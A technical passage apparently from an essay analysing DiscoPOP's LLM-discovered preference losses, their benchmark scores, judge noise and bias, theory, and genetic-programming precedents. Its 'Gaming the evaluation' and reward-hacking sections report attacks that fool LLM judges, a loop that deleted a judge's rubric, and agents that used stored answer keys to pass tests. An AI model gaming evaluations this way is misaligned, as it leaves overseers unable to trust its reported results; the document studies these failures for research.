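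Part of the answer is probably that all pairs share the model's parameters, so an update that lowers ρ on average can still raise it for some pairs. The peak is also close to the start at β = 0.05. ρ adds up changes over every token of an answer, and making each token of a 300-token answer 0.5% more likely raises the log-probability by 1.5. A few updates could therefore carry some pairs over the peak by accident. The loss then pushes those pairs further in the right direction, while pairs at the bottom of the valley contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The pairs that have crossed the peak could come to dominate training and move similar pairs over it too.

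This account is consistent with the failure at β = 0.01, where the peak is five times further away, but no one seems to have tested it. When Lu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter chat model, LRML had lower accuracy on evaluation pairs than DPO, the hinge loss and one other discovered loss. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, TRL, the Hugging Face library they used for training, defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, which is the share with ρ above zero. LRML thus left more pairs on the wrong side of zero than the other three losses did, as one would expect if some pairs fail to cross the valley. The model still did well on MT-Bench, and Lu and colleagues remark that the two measures are not strongly correlated.

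Changing the constant τ would test whether the reversal matters. With τ = 0.25 instead of 0.05, the weight shifts more gradually and the valley and peak vanish, but the loss still goes from logistic to exponential as ρ rises. If models trained with the two versions performed equally well, the strange shape would be a harmless accident. Lu and colleagues varied only β and left tuning such constants separately to future work.

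### Later use

As of August 2026, Hugging Face's TRL library lists LRML as "discopop", one of 15 loss types alongside DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, so a developer can switch to it by changing one setting. A separate setting controls τ and defaults to 0.05, so the experiment with a larger τ is easy to run. β defaults to 0.1, but the original search used 0.05. A developer who changes only the loss type therefore gets a reversed stretch half as wide as in the original search, from −1.19 to 0.72.

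Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also has a recipe for reproducing the original setup, with β and τ both at 0.05 and the original learning rate. It sets the batch size to 64 pairs per GPU, so it matches the original 128 pairs per step only on two GPUs. It also leaves the number of passes through the data at TRL's default of three, while Lu and colleagues used two. Their released code is better for checking the original result closely, and it includes the training scripts for the chat, summarization and IMDb experiments.

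A loss's inclusion in a library is weak evidence of how well it works or how many people use it. The TRL pages repeat the original paper's results and add no new measurements. A later paper, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), discusses combining LRML with its own method, which learns a mirror map, a function that determines how training measures the distance between the model and the reference. The two could in principle work together because LRML replaces only the outer loss, which the other method leaves unchanged, but the paper gives no results for the combination. There seems to be no published independent comparison of LRML and DPO that tunes β and the learning rate separately for each.

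## What a score from a language-model judge is worth

The evidence that LRML improves on DPO comes from Lu and colleagues' own experiments, and a version of GPT-4 judged all of them except the one on film reviews. The search used MT-Bench scores as fitness, and the main test afterwards was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of about 800 single-turn instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers to each instruction, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer.

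*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports that strong language models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But a loss search needs unusually fine distinctions, because all its candidates start from the same model and train on the same pairs, so their scores are close together. A benchmark can tell strong chatbots from weak ones and still be unable to order two similar ones. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compares MT-Bench with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous chatbots. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.90, but their agreement is only 22.6% on a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the scores.

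### The scores of the seven losses

The starting model in the table is the fine-tuned Gemma from which every training run began. A length-controlled (LC) win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The numbers after ± are standard errors, which Lu and colleagues don't give for MT-Bench.

| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | LC win rate against GPT-4 (%) | LC win rate against starting model (%) |
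|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL (dynamic blended adaptive quantile) | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 |
| AQL (adaptive quantile) | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 60.94 ± 0.36 |
| PADLL (performance adaptive decay logistic) | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 |
| AQFL (adaptive quantile feedback) | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 64.41 ± 0.34 |
| CELL (combined exponential and logistic) | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 57.48 ± 0.34 |
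| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
| PFL (policy focused) | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 56.14 ± 0.43 |
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's published model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 59.67 ± 0.42 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 62.76 ± 0.31 |

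Lu and colleagues' headline comparison is LRML's win rate of 13.21% against DPO's 11.23%, but the second DPO model weakens it considerably. With length control, that model wins 14.73% of its comparisons with GPT-4, practically the same as LRML's 14.78%. Against the starting model, the two DPO models are 3.5 points apart, while LRML leads the better of them by only 1.8 points. The standard errors on these win rates against the starting model are between 0.3 and 0.4, so they cannot include the differences between training runs with the same loss and reflect only the limited number of test instructions.

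The losses also rank differently on the two benchmarks. DBAQL came first on MT-Bench, but its win rate against GPT-4 is below DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate against the starting model is the lowest of all eleven losses. Of the four baselines, KTO has by far the lowest MT-Bench score but the highest raw win rate. Over the seven found losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and the win rate against GPT-4 is 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Two random orderings of seven items have a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. Without PFL, which is last on both, the correlation is −0.09. The order of these seven losses on MT-Bench therefore carries almost no information about their AlpacaEval results. A weak correlation is to be expected, because the losses were picked for their high MT-Bench scores and so cover a narrow range.

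Models trained with the seven discovered losses win an average of 11.6% of their comparisons with GPT-4, the same as the two DPO models. The win rates of individual models differ by more than their standard errors, so some models are probably better than others at this task. But each loss was used in only one training run, so it is impossible to tell whether the differences come from the losses or from variation between runs.

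The other test judged by GPT-4 is TL;DR, in which the model summarizes Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared summaries of 694 posts with summaries that people had preferred. PADLL won 88.5% of the comparisons, DPO 88.3% and LRML 87.6%, each with a standard error of about one point. With length control, DPO won 82.8%, LRML 81.9% and PADLL 76.1%. Against the starting model's summaries, LRML was slightly behind DPO in the raw win rate (53.5% to 54.4%) and slightly ahead with length control (55.1% to 54.6%). These results show that LRML works on a second task, but not that it beats DPO there.

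### The best of many noisy scores

DBAQL leads DPO by 0.090 on MT-Bench, which is about 14 points in total over 160 answers. LRML's lead of 0.028 is four or five points in total. The two DPO models, trained with the same loss and recipe, differ by 0.078.

The published log suggests that chance can make an even larger difference. PADLL, the twelfth proposal, is DPO's loss with half the weight on pairs with a negative ρ. The next proposal differs only in subtracting a margin of 0.2 from ρ, so βρ changes by only 0.01 and the lower weight applies to pairs with ρ below 0.2 instead of below 0. Its fitness was 7.613, which is 0.328 lower than PADLL's. The margin may have had some real effect, since every pair starts at ρ = 0, but an effect more than three times DBAQL's entire lead would be surprising. Part of the noise comes from the grading. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware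 Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that the same model often receives different grades on the same MT-Bench question.

Such noise tends to make the top-scoring candidates in a search look better than they are. Suppose all 100 candidates are equally good, and each fitness is their common true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. Two runs with the same loss would then differ by about 0.08 on average, like the two DPO models. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score would be about 0.18 too high, which is twice DBAQL's lead over DPO. The seventh-highest score would be about 0.10 too high. If the common true value were 7.80, the first and seventh scores would be about 7.98 and 7.90, which are the scores of DBAQL and PFL.

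The candidates were not equally good, as the score of 6.425 for the faulty label-smoothing loss shows. If only 30 of them were serious contenders, the best would score 0.14 too high. The noise estimate is also rough, because it comes from a single pair of models. The found losses' MT-Bench scores are still what one would expect if the losses were no better than DPO, but the calculation doesn't prove that they are no better.

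Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the more realistic case in which candidates do differ. If s is the standard deviation of their true quality and e that of the noise, the score of the best of K candidates is too high by, on average,

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,  with σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ²

Here κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 2.51 for 100. If the candidates don't really differ, h² is 0 and the result is the 0.18 calculated earlier. If real differences were as large as the noise (s = e = 0.07), the best of 100 would score 0.25 above the average candidate, and half of that advantage would be real.

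Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had open language models from the Qwen family repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks had definite answers, so a judge's preferences didn't contribute to the gap. The size of the gap doesn't carry over to MT-Bench, which has 80 questions and graded answers, but the cause does, because the loop still reuses one small test for every decision.

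In the DiscoPOP search, repeating the training runs would reduce the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.07 per run, a lead of 0.090 would reach two standard errors after about five runs of each loss. LRML's lead of 0.028 over DPO would need about 50 runs of each, which together would take as much training as the whole search.

### What the judge likes

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, apply Goodhart's law to automated research: a stand-in for the real goal can lose its value as a measure once it becomes the target of optimization. In a loss search, this can happen in several ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a useful breakdown of a judge's score:

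score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores can lead to selecting a loss that was merely lucky, but more runs or more questions reduce that problem. Bias is the judge's consistent preference for something other than quality, so repeating the test doesn't remove it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a bias that adds the same amount to every score only shifts the whole curve. Such a bias doesn't change the ranking of losses, but biases toward features that differ between the trained models, above all answer length, can distort it.

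*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a preference for longer answers of 17.3% in language-model judges and 12.9% in people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The choice of judge can also raise or lower scores. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grade the same MT-Bench answers, and the average fell from 3.36 to 2.48. Scores from two searches are therefore comparable only if both used the same version of the judge.

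Lu and colleagues' results show signs of a length effect. Controlling for length lowers all eleven models' win rates against the starting model by 12 to 18 points. DPO's falls from 78.7% to 63.3% and LRML's from 79.3% to 65.2%. Preference training apparently made the answers longer, which raised their win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Because the correction is about the same size for DPO and LRML, length doesn't explain LRML's lead on this test. Length may still have influenced the search. MT-Bench doesn't correct for it, so a loss could have gained fitness merely by producing longer answers.

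Biases do more damage when a model trains directly on the judge's scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the result was used as the reward. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but did not influence training.

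With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied. In the medical runs, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even then, the panel's verdict depended on whether it had the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less concise and less accurate, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, but larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge.

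A loss search optimizes against the judge much less strongly than training on its grades does. In the DiscoPOP search, the gradients came from preference pairs, and GPT-4's grades only influenced which loss functions were proposed next and which ones made the final list. A model can hardly learn a judge's peculiarities in detail that way, but it could still pick up a broad preference, such as for longer responses, if some losses encourage it more than others.

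### Gaming the evaluation

A judge can also fail completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models" that return the same fixed text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, text that only praised itself had win rates below 1%, but text that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt succeeded by making the judge evaluate a made-up exchange instead of the real one. After an automated search for a better opening string, this text reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. It also scored 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench, well above the score for every loss in the table.

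Newer judges have had similar weaknesses. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers as correct in up to 35% of cases when they consisted only of punctuation, such as a colon.

These attacks needed a deliberate search for text that fools the judge, and a model trained on ordinary preference pairs is very unlikely to produce such text by chance. The proposer could write only a loss function, so it also had little opportunity to influence the scoring, and its published proposals contain no attempt to do so.

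The risk grows when the proposer can change more of the system. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop in which a language model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without ratings, and the scoring program silently defaulted every rating to 3. Because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the placeholder. In another case, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. This is one engineer's account of his own systems, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

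A flaw in the scoring program and a rule that kept whatever scored best were enough to produce the rewrite that deleted the rubric, without any intent to cheat. Small flaws like this are easy to miss. The sixth fitness value in Lu and colleagues' log is 7.60062893, which equals 1,208.5 divided by 159. Apparently one of the 160 grades was missing, and the program averaged the rest. Leaving out a single answer hardly matters, but if a loss produced a model that often gave ungradable answers, leaving them out could raise that loss's score.

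### Remedies and their limits

Length control, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), addresses the best-known bias. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the corrected win rate leaves out the effect of length. *RainbowPO* reports that this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. But the correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), asking the same model for shorter or longer answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, a range three times LRML's lead over DPO. The method also doesn't correct for other aspects of style or for text that fools the judge. Zheng and colleagues' fixed text even did better with length control than without it, because it was short.

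Held-out tasks protect against luck on the test used for the search. AlpacaEval and TL;DR were held out for the seven losses as a group, but not for the choice of LRML, because Lu and colleagues used the results on those tasks to single it out. If seven losses were equally good and each win rate had a standard error of one point, the highest win rate would on average be 1.35 points above the group's mean by chance alone. Avoiding this bias would require choosing the loss first and then testing it on new questions. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items were enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. They calculate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

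New tasks don't protect against a bias that the old and new judges share, and GPT-4 models judged all three chat and summary tests. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes using a panel of different models instead of one judge. A panel works best when its members have different biases, such as Claude Sonnet 4's bias toward short answers. If most members share a bias, the majority vote will have it too.

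Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in a search for programs that solve logic puzzles. They combined 42 scoring functions written by language models and gave more weight to those that agreed with the rest. They acknowledge that this procedure can't distinguish a well-informed majority from an echo chamber. The combined score also didn't clearly beat a single scoring function based on an expert's idea. Two runs with the same setup, both using the expert-based function, reached puzzles with 2,560 and 640 variables, while a run with the combined score reached 1,280. The judges on a panel can also all lack the same knowledge. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests judges on difficult pairs of answers, GPT-4o was right only 57% of the time.

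The most thorough remedy is to replace the judge with a reward that a program can check, such as the answer to a math problem or the points in a game. Selection still favors lucky scores, as in Hu and Tang's experiment, and in control tasks the result of a training run also depends heavily on the random seed. A higher score also doesn't prove that the reward was good. Mahmoud and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning can improve a model's results even with spurious rewards. A more basic difficulty for preference losses is that developers use preference data mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is helpful. People disagree about those qualities too. In the human ratings of MT-Bench answers that *STABLEVAL* (2026) analyzed, all the raters of an answer agreed in only 16.6% of cases.

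## Whether the discovered preference losses are new functions

Lu and colleagues call the losses from their search "previously unknown", which can mean that nobody had written the function before, that nobody had used it to train on preference pairs even if it was used elsewhere, or that nobody had stated the reason for giving a loss that shape. IPO's squared loss was new in the last two senses. Statisticians have used the function for two centuries, but its use on preference pairs was new, and so was the argument that a finite target for ρ keeps β effective even when raters are unanimous.

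Changing one constant is enough to produce new code, but whether a function or a principle is new depends on what people had already worked out by hand.

### The hand-designed families

In generalized preference optimization (GPO), which Tang and colleagues described four months before DiscoPOP, a loss is a scalar function f of βρ. They took the candidates for f from the literature on binary classification and listed six. Three were already in use as DPO, SLiC and IPO. The others had no counterpart in preference optimization:

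- The exponential loss, e^(−βρ), known from the AdaBoost algorithm of 1995.
- The truncated squared loss, max(0, 1 − βρ)², a smooth relative of the hinge loss.
- The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^(βρ))², which dates from 2008 and is robust to outliers.

Tang and colleagues trained models with all six, so the exponential part of LRML was already a published preference loss.

Generalized Preference Optimization presents GPO as a family of convex functions, whose slope never decreases as βρ grows, but its basic theorem doesn't need convexity. According to the theorem, the model that minimizes f(βρ) is also the best KL-regularized model for the reward function that minimizes f on the reward differences. The proof only replaces the reward with β · log(π/π_ref), as in the derivation of DPO, so it also holds for LRML.

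Convexity also matters for Bayes consistency. If f is convex and differentiable and has a negative slope at 0, the minimizer favors whichever answer most raters prefer. LRML is not convex, and its slope at 0 is not negative. The Savage loss, which is on Tang and colleagues' own list, is not convex either, because it is concave below βρ = −0.69.

Their account of how a loss keeps the model near the reference also relies on these conditions. Near the starting point,

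f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βρ + ½ f″(0) · (βρ)²

When f′(0) is negative, the middle term favors the chosen answer, and when f″(0) is positive, the last term pulls ρ back toward 0. Every smooth convex loss therefore starts out like IPO, with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. This factor is 0.5 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss. For LRML, f′(0) is +0.78 and f″(0) is −4.4, so both terms have the opposite sign and the last one pushes ρ away from 0.

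A new f may not make much difference. In Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments, the six functions reached similar peak win rates at a similar KL divergence. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. The choice of β seemed to matter more than the choice of f, but the DiscoPOP search kept β fixed.

Other families leave f alone and change what goes into it. SimPO, a method from 2024, subtracts a fixed margin and divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. GPT-4's first logged proposal also subtracted a margin, but dividing by length was impossible because the function didn't receive the lengths. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* replaces the KL divergence with a Bregman divergence, a broader class of distance measures. In place of βρ, the loss then uses

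β · [φ⁻¹(π(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l)) + φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_l))]

where φ⁻¹ is an increasing function, and choosing the logarithm gives DPO again. GPT-4 had the inputs to try other choices, but none of the seven losses does so.

### Where the seven losses belong

In the table, L, H and E are the logistic, hinge and exponential losses of βρ, unless another input follows in parentheses. The formulas follow GPT-4's code at β = 0.05.

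| Loss | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CELL | 0.5·L + 0.5·E | ρ |
| PADLL | 0.9·L if ρ ≥ 0, 0.45·L if ρ < 0 | ρ |
| LRML | (1 − σ(ρ))·L + σ(ρ)·E | ρ |
| AQL | q·L + (1 − q)·H, with q = σ(β(m − ρ)) | ρ and, very slightly, the batch |
| AQFL | r·L + (1 − r)·H, with r = σ(0.1·d) | ρ and the batch |
| DBAQL | c·L(βρ/0.9) + (1 − c)·E(0.9βρ), with c = σ(variance of ρ) | ρ and the batch |
| PFL | 0.5·L(ρ) if π(y_w) > π(y_l), otherwise 2·H(ρ) | ρ and the trained model's own probabilities |

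CELL is the simplest case. It is convex and always decreasing, and its slope with respect to βρ is −0.75 at βρ = 0, so it meets all of Tang and colleagues' conditions. Its factor in the IPO comparison is 0.83, between those of the two losses it combines. No earlier preference loss seems to use this exact mixture, but anyone could have built it from the losses on the GPO list.

PADLL's value jumps from 0.31 to 0.62 as ρ rises through 0, so a pair's loss doubles just as the model starts to get it right. The jump doesn't affect training, which uses only the slope, and the slope is negative on both sides. Adding 0.31 to the left branch removes the jump without changing any gradient. The resulting function is continuous and always decreasing, but it isn't convex because it gets steeper at ρ = 0.

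AQL depends on the batch in form but hardly in effect. Its formula is

m = 0.5 + 0.01 · (σ(average ρ) − 0.5)

so m always lies between 0.495 and 0.505. After multiplication by β, the batch can move the input of q by no more than 0.00025 in either direction. AQL is therefore practically a function of ρ alone, with q = σ(0.025 − βρ). It has the same construction as LRML, with the hinge loss in place of the exponential loss and a weight that shifts 20 times more slowly. Like LRML, it isn't convex near ρ = 0, but it decreases everywhere.

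In AQFL, d is the distance between a pair's ρ and a reference point that depends on the average and spread of ρ in the batch. The farther a pair is from that point, the more weight the logistic loss gets. Lu and colleagues trained with two pairs at a time on each GPU, so the batch statistics come from two numbers. If one pair has a ρ of 20 and the other has a ρ of 0, the reference point is about 3.4 and the second pair gets a logistic weight of 0.58, compared with 0.50 if both had a ρ of 0. The same pair can therefore have a different loss depending on which other pair shares its GPU, so AQFL can't be written as a function f(βρ).

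DBAQL depends on the batch only through the variance of ρ, despite the word "quantile" in its name. For a batch of two pairs, the variance is half the squared difference between their values of ρ. At the start of training, the variance is 0 and c is 0.5, so DBAQL is nearly the same as CELL. Once the two values differ by more than 3.2, c is above 0.99 and DBAQL is practically DPO's loss with β at 0.056 instead of 0.05.

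In between, the gradient also passes through c. The logistic loss is lower than the exponential loss near ρ = 0, so training can reduce the total by moving the two pairs apart, which increases c. Suppose one pair has reached ρ = 2 and the other is still at 0. The direct gradient for the second pair pushes toward its chosen answer, but the gradient through the variance is about four times as strong and pushes toward the *rejected* one. The net push toward the rejected answer is 3.7 times as strong as DPO's push toward the chosen one. For a pair at ρ = 0, this reversal occurs when the other pair's ρ is between about 0.25 and 2.8. At least two of the seven losses, this one and LRML, can therefore train in the wrong direction.

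PFL also falls outside the GPO family because it branches on whether the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either to the reference model. Two pairs with ρ = 0 can therefore have different slopes, −0.25 if the model already prefers the chosen answer and −2 if it doesn't. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities because these are summed over tokens, so the branch may depend more on length than on quality.

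The code also omits β, so the hinge loss becomes flat at ρ = 1. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 4 in log-probability, the pair stops contributing to training once the gap shrinks to 3, when the trained model still favors the rejected answer.

### Other losses that are not convex

Lu and colleagues point out that LRML is not convex, but some earlier preference losses were not convex either. For example, ROPO, from April 2024, uses a weighted sum of the logistic loss and the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(βρ)). The sigmoid loss levels off for badly ordered pairs, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

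Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the reason why this works. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, meaning that f(x) + f(−x) is constant, in this case 1. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) · f(x) + ε · f(−x) = (1 − 2ε) · f(x) + ε

Wrong labels only shrink the curve and shift it vertically, so its minimum stays in the same place as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

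LRML doesn't have this property. Its sum f(x) + f(−x) is 1.69 at x = 0 and 2.26 at x = 2, close to DPO's 2.25 at x = 2. This theory therefore doesn't support Lu and colleagues' suggestion that LRML catches bad labels, and for pairs with x far from 0, LRML is about as exposed to bad labels as DPO is.

Nishimori and colleagues also tested their idea on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On one of their two datasets, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% for DPO, from 62.9% to 58.4% for ROPO's blend, and only from 63.3% to 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. All the methods used β = 0.1, and part of the difference could arise because that value suits some losses better than others.

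A later hand-designed loss, *FocalPO*, resembles PADLL more closely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also reduced the weight of misordered pairs, citing evidence that DPO rarely corrects them. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by p^0.05, where p = σ(βρ). This reduction is much gentler than PADLL's sudden halving, since the factor is 0.97 at βρ = 0 and still 0.89 at βρ = −2.2.

With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, FocalPO had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Giving misordered pairs more weight, as the original focal loss does for hard examples, performed worse than DPO. These results make PADLL's idea more plausible, although the experiment didn't test PADLL itself. PADLL came before FocalPO, but ROPO's sigmoid term had already reduced the influence of badly misordered pairs.

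### What later theory allows

Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimizing a preference loss ranks answers correctly if the loss is classification-calibrated. This condition is weaker than Tang and colleagues' requirement that the loss be convex and have a negative slope at zero, because it constrains only where the expected loss is lowest.

The expected LRML loss is lowest when the model favors the answer most raters prefer, whatever the size of the majority. For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and let x be βρ with A as the chosen answer. The expected loss is then 0.6 · f(x) + 0.4 · f(−x), where f is the LRML loss. Its minimum is 0.738, at x = 0.78, where the model favors A. The lowest value when the model favors B is 0.808, at x = −0.25.

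However, the theorem doesn't cover how training reaches that minimum. Starting from x = 0 and following the slope, this pair would go to −0.25 and stay there. This gap in the theory hardly matters for a convex loss, which has no second local minimum where training could get stuck, but it is the main problem for LRML.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) approach the question through models of human choice. DPO first uses σ to turn βρ into a probability that a rater chooses the answer, then scores that probability with −log. The second step is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Zhou and colleagues prove that any strictly decreasing f can be split into two such steps, whether or not it is convex. The first step can come from a class of choice models broader than Bradley–Terry, including some in which raters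 may decline to choose.

CELL fits this theory, as do PADLL with its gap closed and AQL with m fixed at 0.5. LRML doesn't, because it rises between its valley and its peak. IPO doesn't either, because its squared loss rises again beyond its target, so a loss that doesn't fit the theory isn't necessarily bad. Fitting the theory is also only weak evidence that a loss is good, since the theorem admits every strictly decreasing curve and doesn't predict which one will train the better model.

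### Known parts, unfamiliar shape

There is a good case that the search found little new. All seven losses consist of logistic, hinge and exponential losses, with weights that are fixed, switch at a threshold or follow a sigmoid. The opening message to GPT-4 contained the logistic and hinge losses but not the exponential loss, which is a textbook function and was already on Tang and colleagues' list. CELL lies between two known losses, and DBAQL turns into DPO with a slightly larger β as pairs move apart. PADLL gives less weight to examples that look like errors, which is an old idea from robust statistics.

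LRML is the best evidence that some of the discovered losses are new. Someone following Tang and colleagues' conditions would have rejected it before training, because it initially pushes the model in the wrong direction. GPT-4 could propose it because the search had no such requirement and judged each loss only by its result. LRML does seem to have been new as a preference loss. But a random formula would probably break the conditions too, so an unusual shape counts as a discovery only if it trains better models. The evidence that LRML does so is weak.

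A new principle is harder to find in LRML, because its unusual shape depends on an arbitrary constant. The moving weight reverses the slope only because the exponential loss is 0.307 higher than the logistic loss at ρ = 0. Adding 0.307 to the logistic loss would close this gap. The added constant would not affect the slope in DPO, but in LRML it would remove the valley and the peak and change the starting slope from +0.039 to −0.0375. Training with this version, like training with a larger τ, would test whether the reversal matters.

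## Language models compared with genetic programming

Researchers searched for losses by randomly changing formulas long before language models could propose losses. Random changes also produce oddly shaped losses like LRML, so the case for using a language model depends on whether it finds good losses with fewer inner training runs.

### Random edits to a formula

Genetic programming represents a formula as a tree. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−x)), looks like this:

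```
log
└── +
    ├── 1
    └── exp
        └── negate
            └── x
```

A mutation changes a random node or replaces the branch below it. The table shows what some single changes do when training starts at x = 0 and should raise x.

| Change | New formula | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| + becomes − | log(1 − e^(−x)) | Breaks at once: minus infinity at x = 0, undefined below |
| x becomes 1 | log(1 + e^(−1)) | Nothing happens, because the loss is constant |
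| 1 becomes x | log(x + e^(−x)) | Holds x at 0, where the loss is lowest |
| negate becomes exp | log(1 + e^(e^x)) | Lowers x |
| log becomes exp | e^(1 + e^(−x)) | Raises x, but the loss is 1.4 billion at x = −3 |
| + becomes max | log(max(1, e^(−x))) | Works: equals max(0, −x), the old perceptron loss |

Crossover swaps branches between two formulas. For example, swapping 1 − x in the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − x), with e^(−x) in the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−x)), produces two children. One is max(0, e^(−x)), which is the exponential loss. The other is log(2 − x), which is undefined for x ≥ 2. A program then trains a model with each child and selects the formulas with the highest fitness to produce more children.

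Genetic programming edits a loss at random, and most of these edits fail because the parts of a loss have to fit together. It makes up for this by testing very many candidates.

### Searches with thousands of candidates

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for losses for value-based agents such as DQN. Each candidate is a graph of at most 20 operations that turns one step of experience into a loss. The 26 permitted operations include addition, maximum, logarithm and small neural networks. Every operation has fixed input types, which prevents meaningless expressions such as the logarithm of an action.

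The program keeps a population of 300 candidates and changes them by mutation, without crossover. In each cycle, it draws 25 candidates at random, copies the fittest and swaps one operation in the copy for a random one that takes random inputs. The copy then replaces the oldest member of the population.

The program runs several quick checks on each candidate before full training. It rejects graphs whose output isn't a single number or doesn't depend on the agent's network. It also computes each loss on ten random inputs, and if the results match those of an earlier candidate, it reuses the old score. Finally, the candidate has to train an agent to succeed at CartPole, a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. Late in a search, about 70% of new candidates were duplicates and the CartPole test removed about 40% of the rest, so about 18% went on to the harder tasks. One search covered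 about 20,000 candidates in three days on 300 processors, or roughly one processor-hour per candidate.

Starting from random formulas, with CartPole and a moon-landing game as training tasks, the search rediscovered DQN's squared temporal-difference error. With CartPole alone, it returned the same loss without the discount factor γ. A warm start from DQN raised the final training performance by 40% and led to a loss that Co-Reyes and colleagues call DQNReg:

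(Q − Y)² + 0.1 · Q

Here Q is the agent's estimate for the action it took and Y is the target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Completing the square gives (Q − Y + 0.05)² plus terms that don't affect the gradient, so DQNReg is exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the value estimates by up to 5, which fits what Co-Reyes and colleagues found, that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values. DQN tends to overestimate, so lowering its estimates can help. Small per-step penalties are common in reinforcement learning, and the factor 0.1 probably came from the operation list, which includes multiplication by 0.1.

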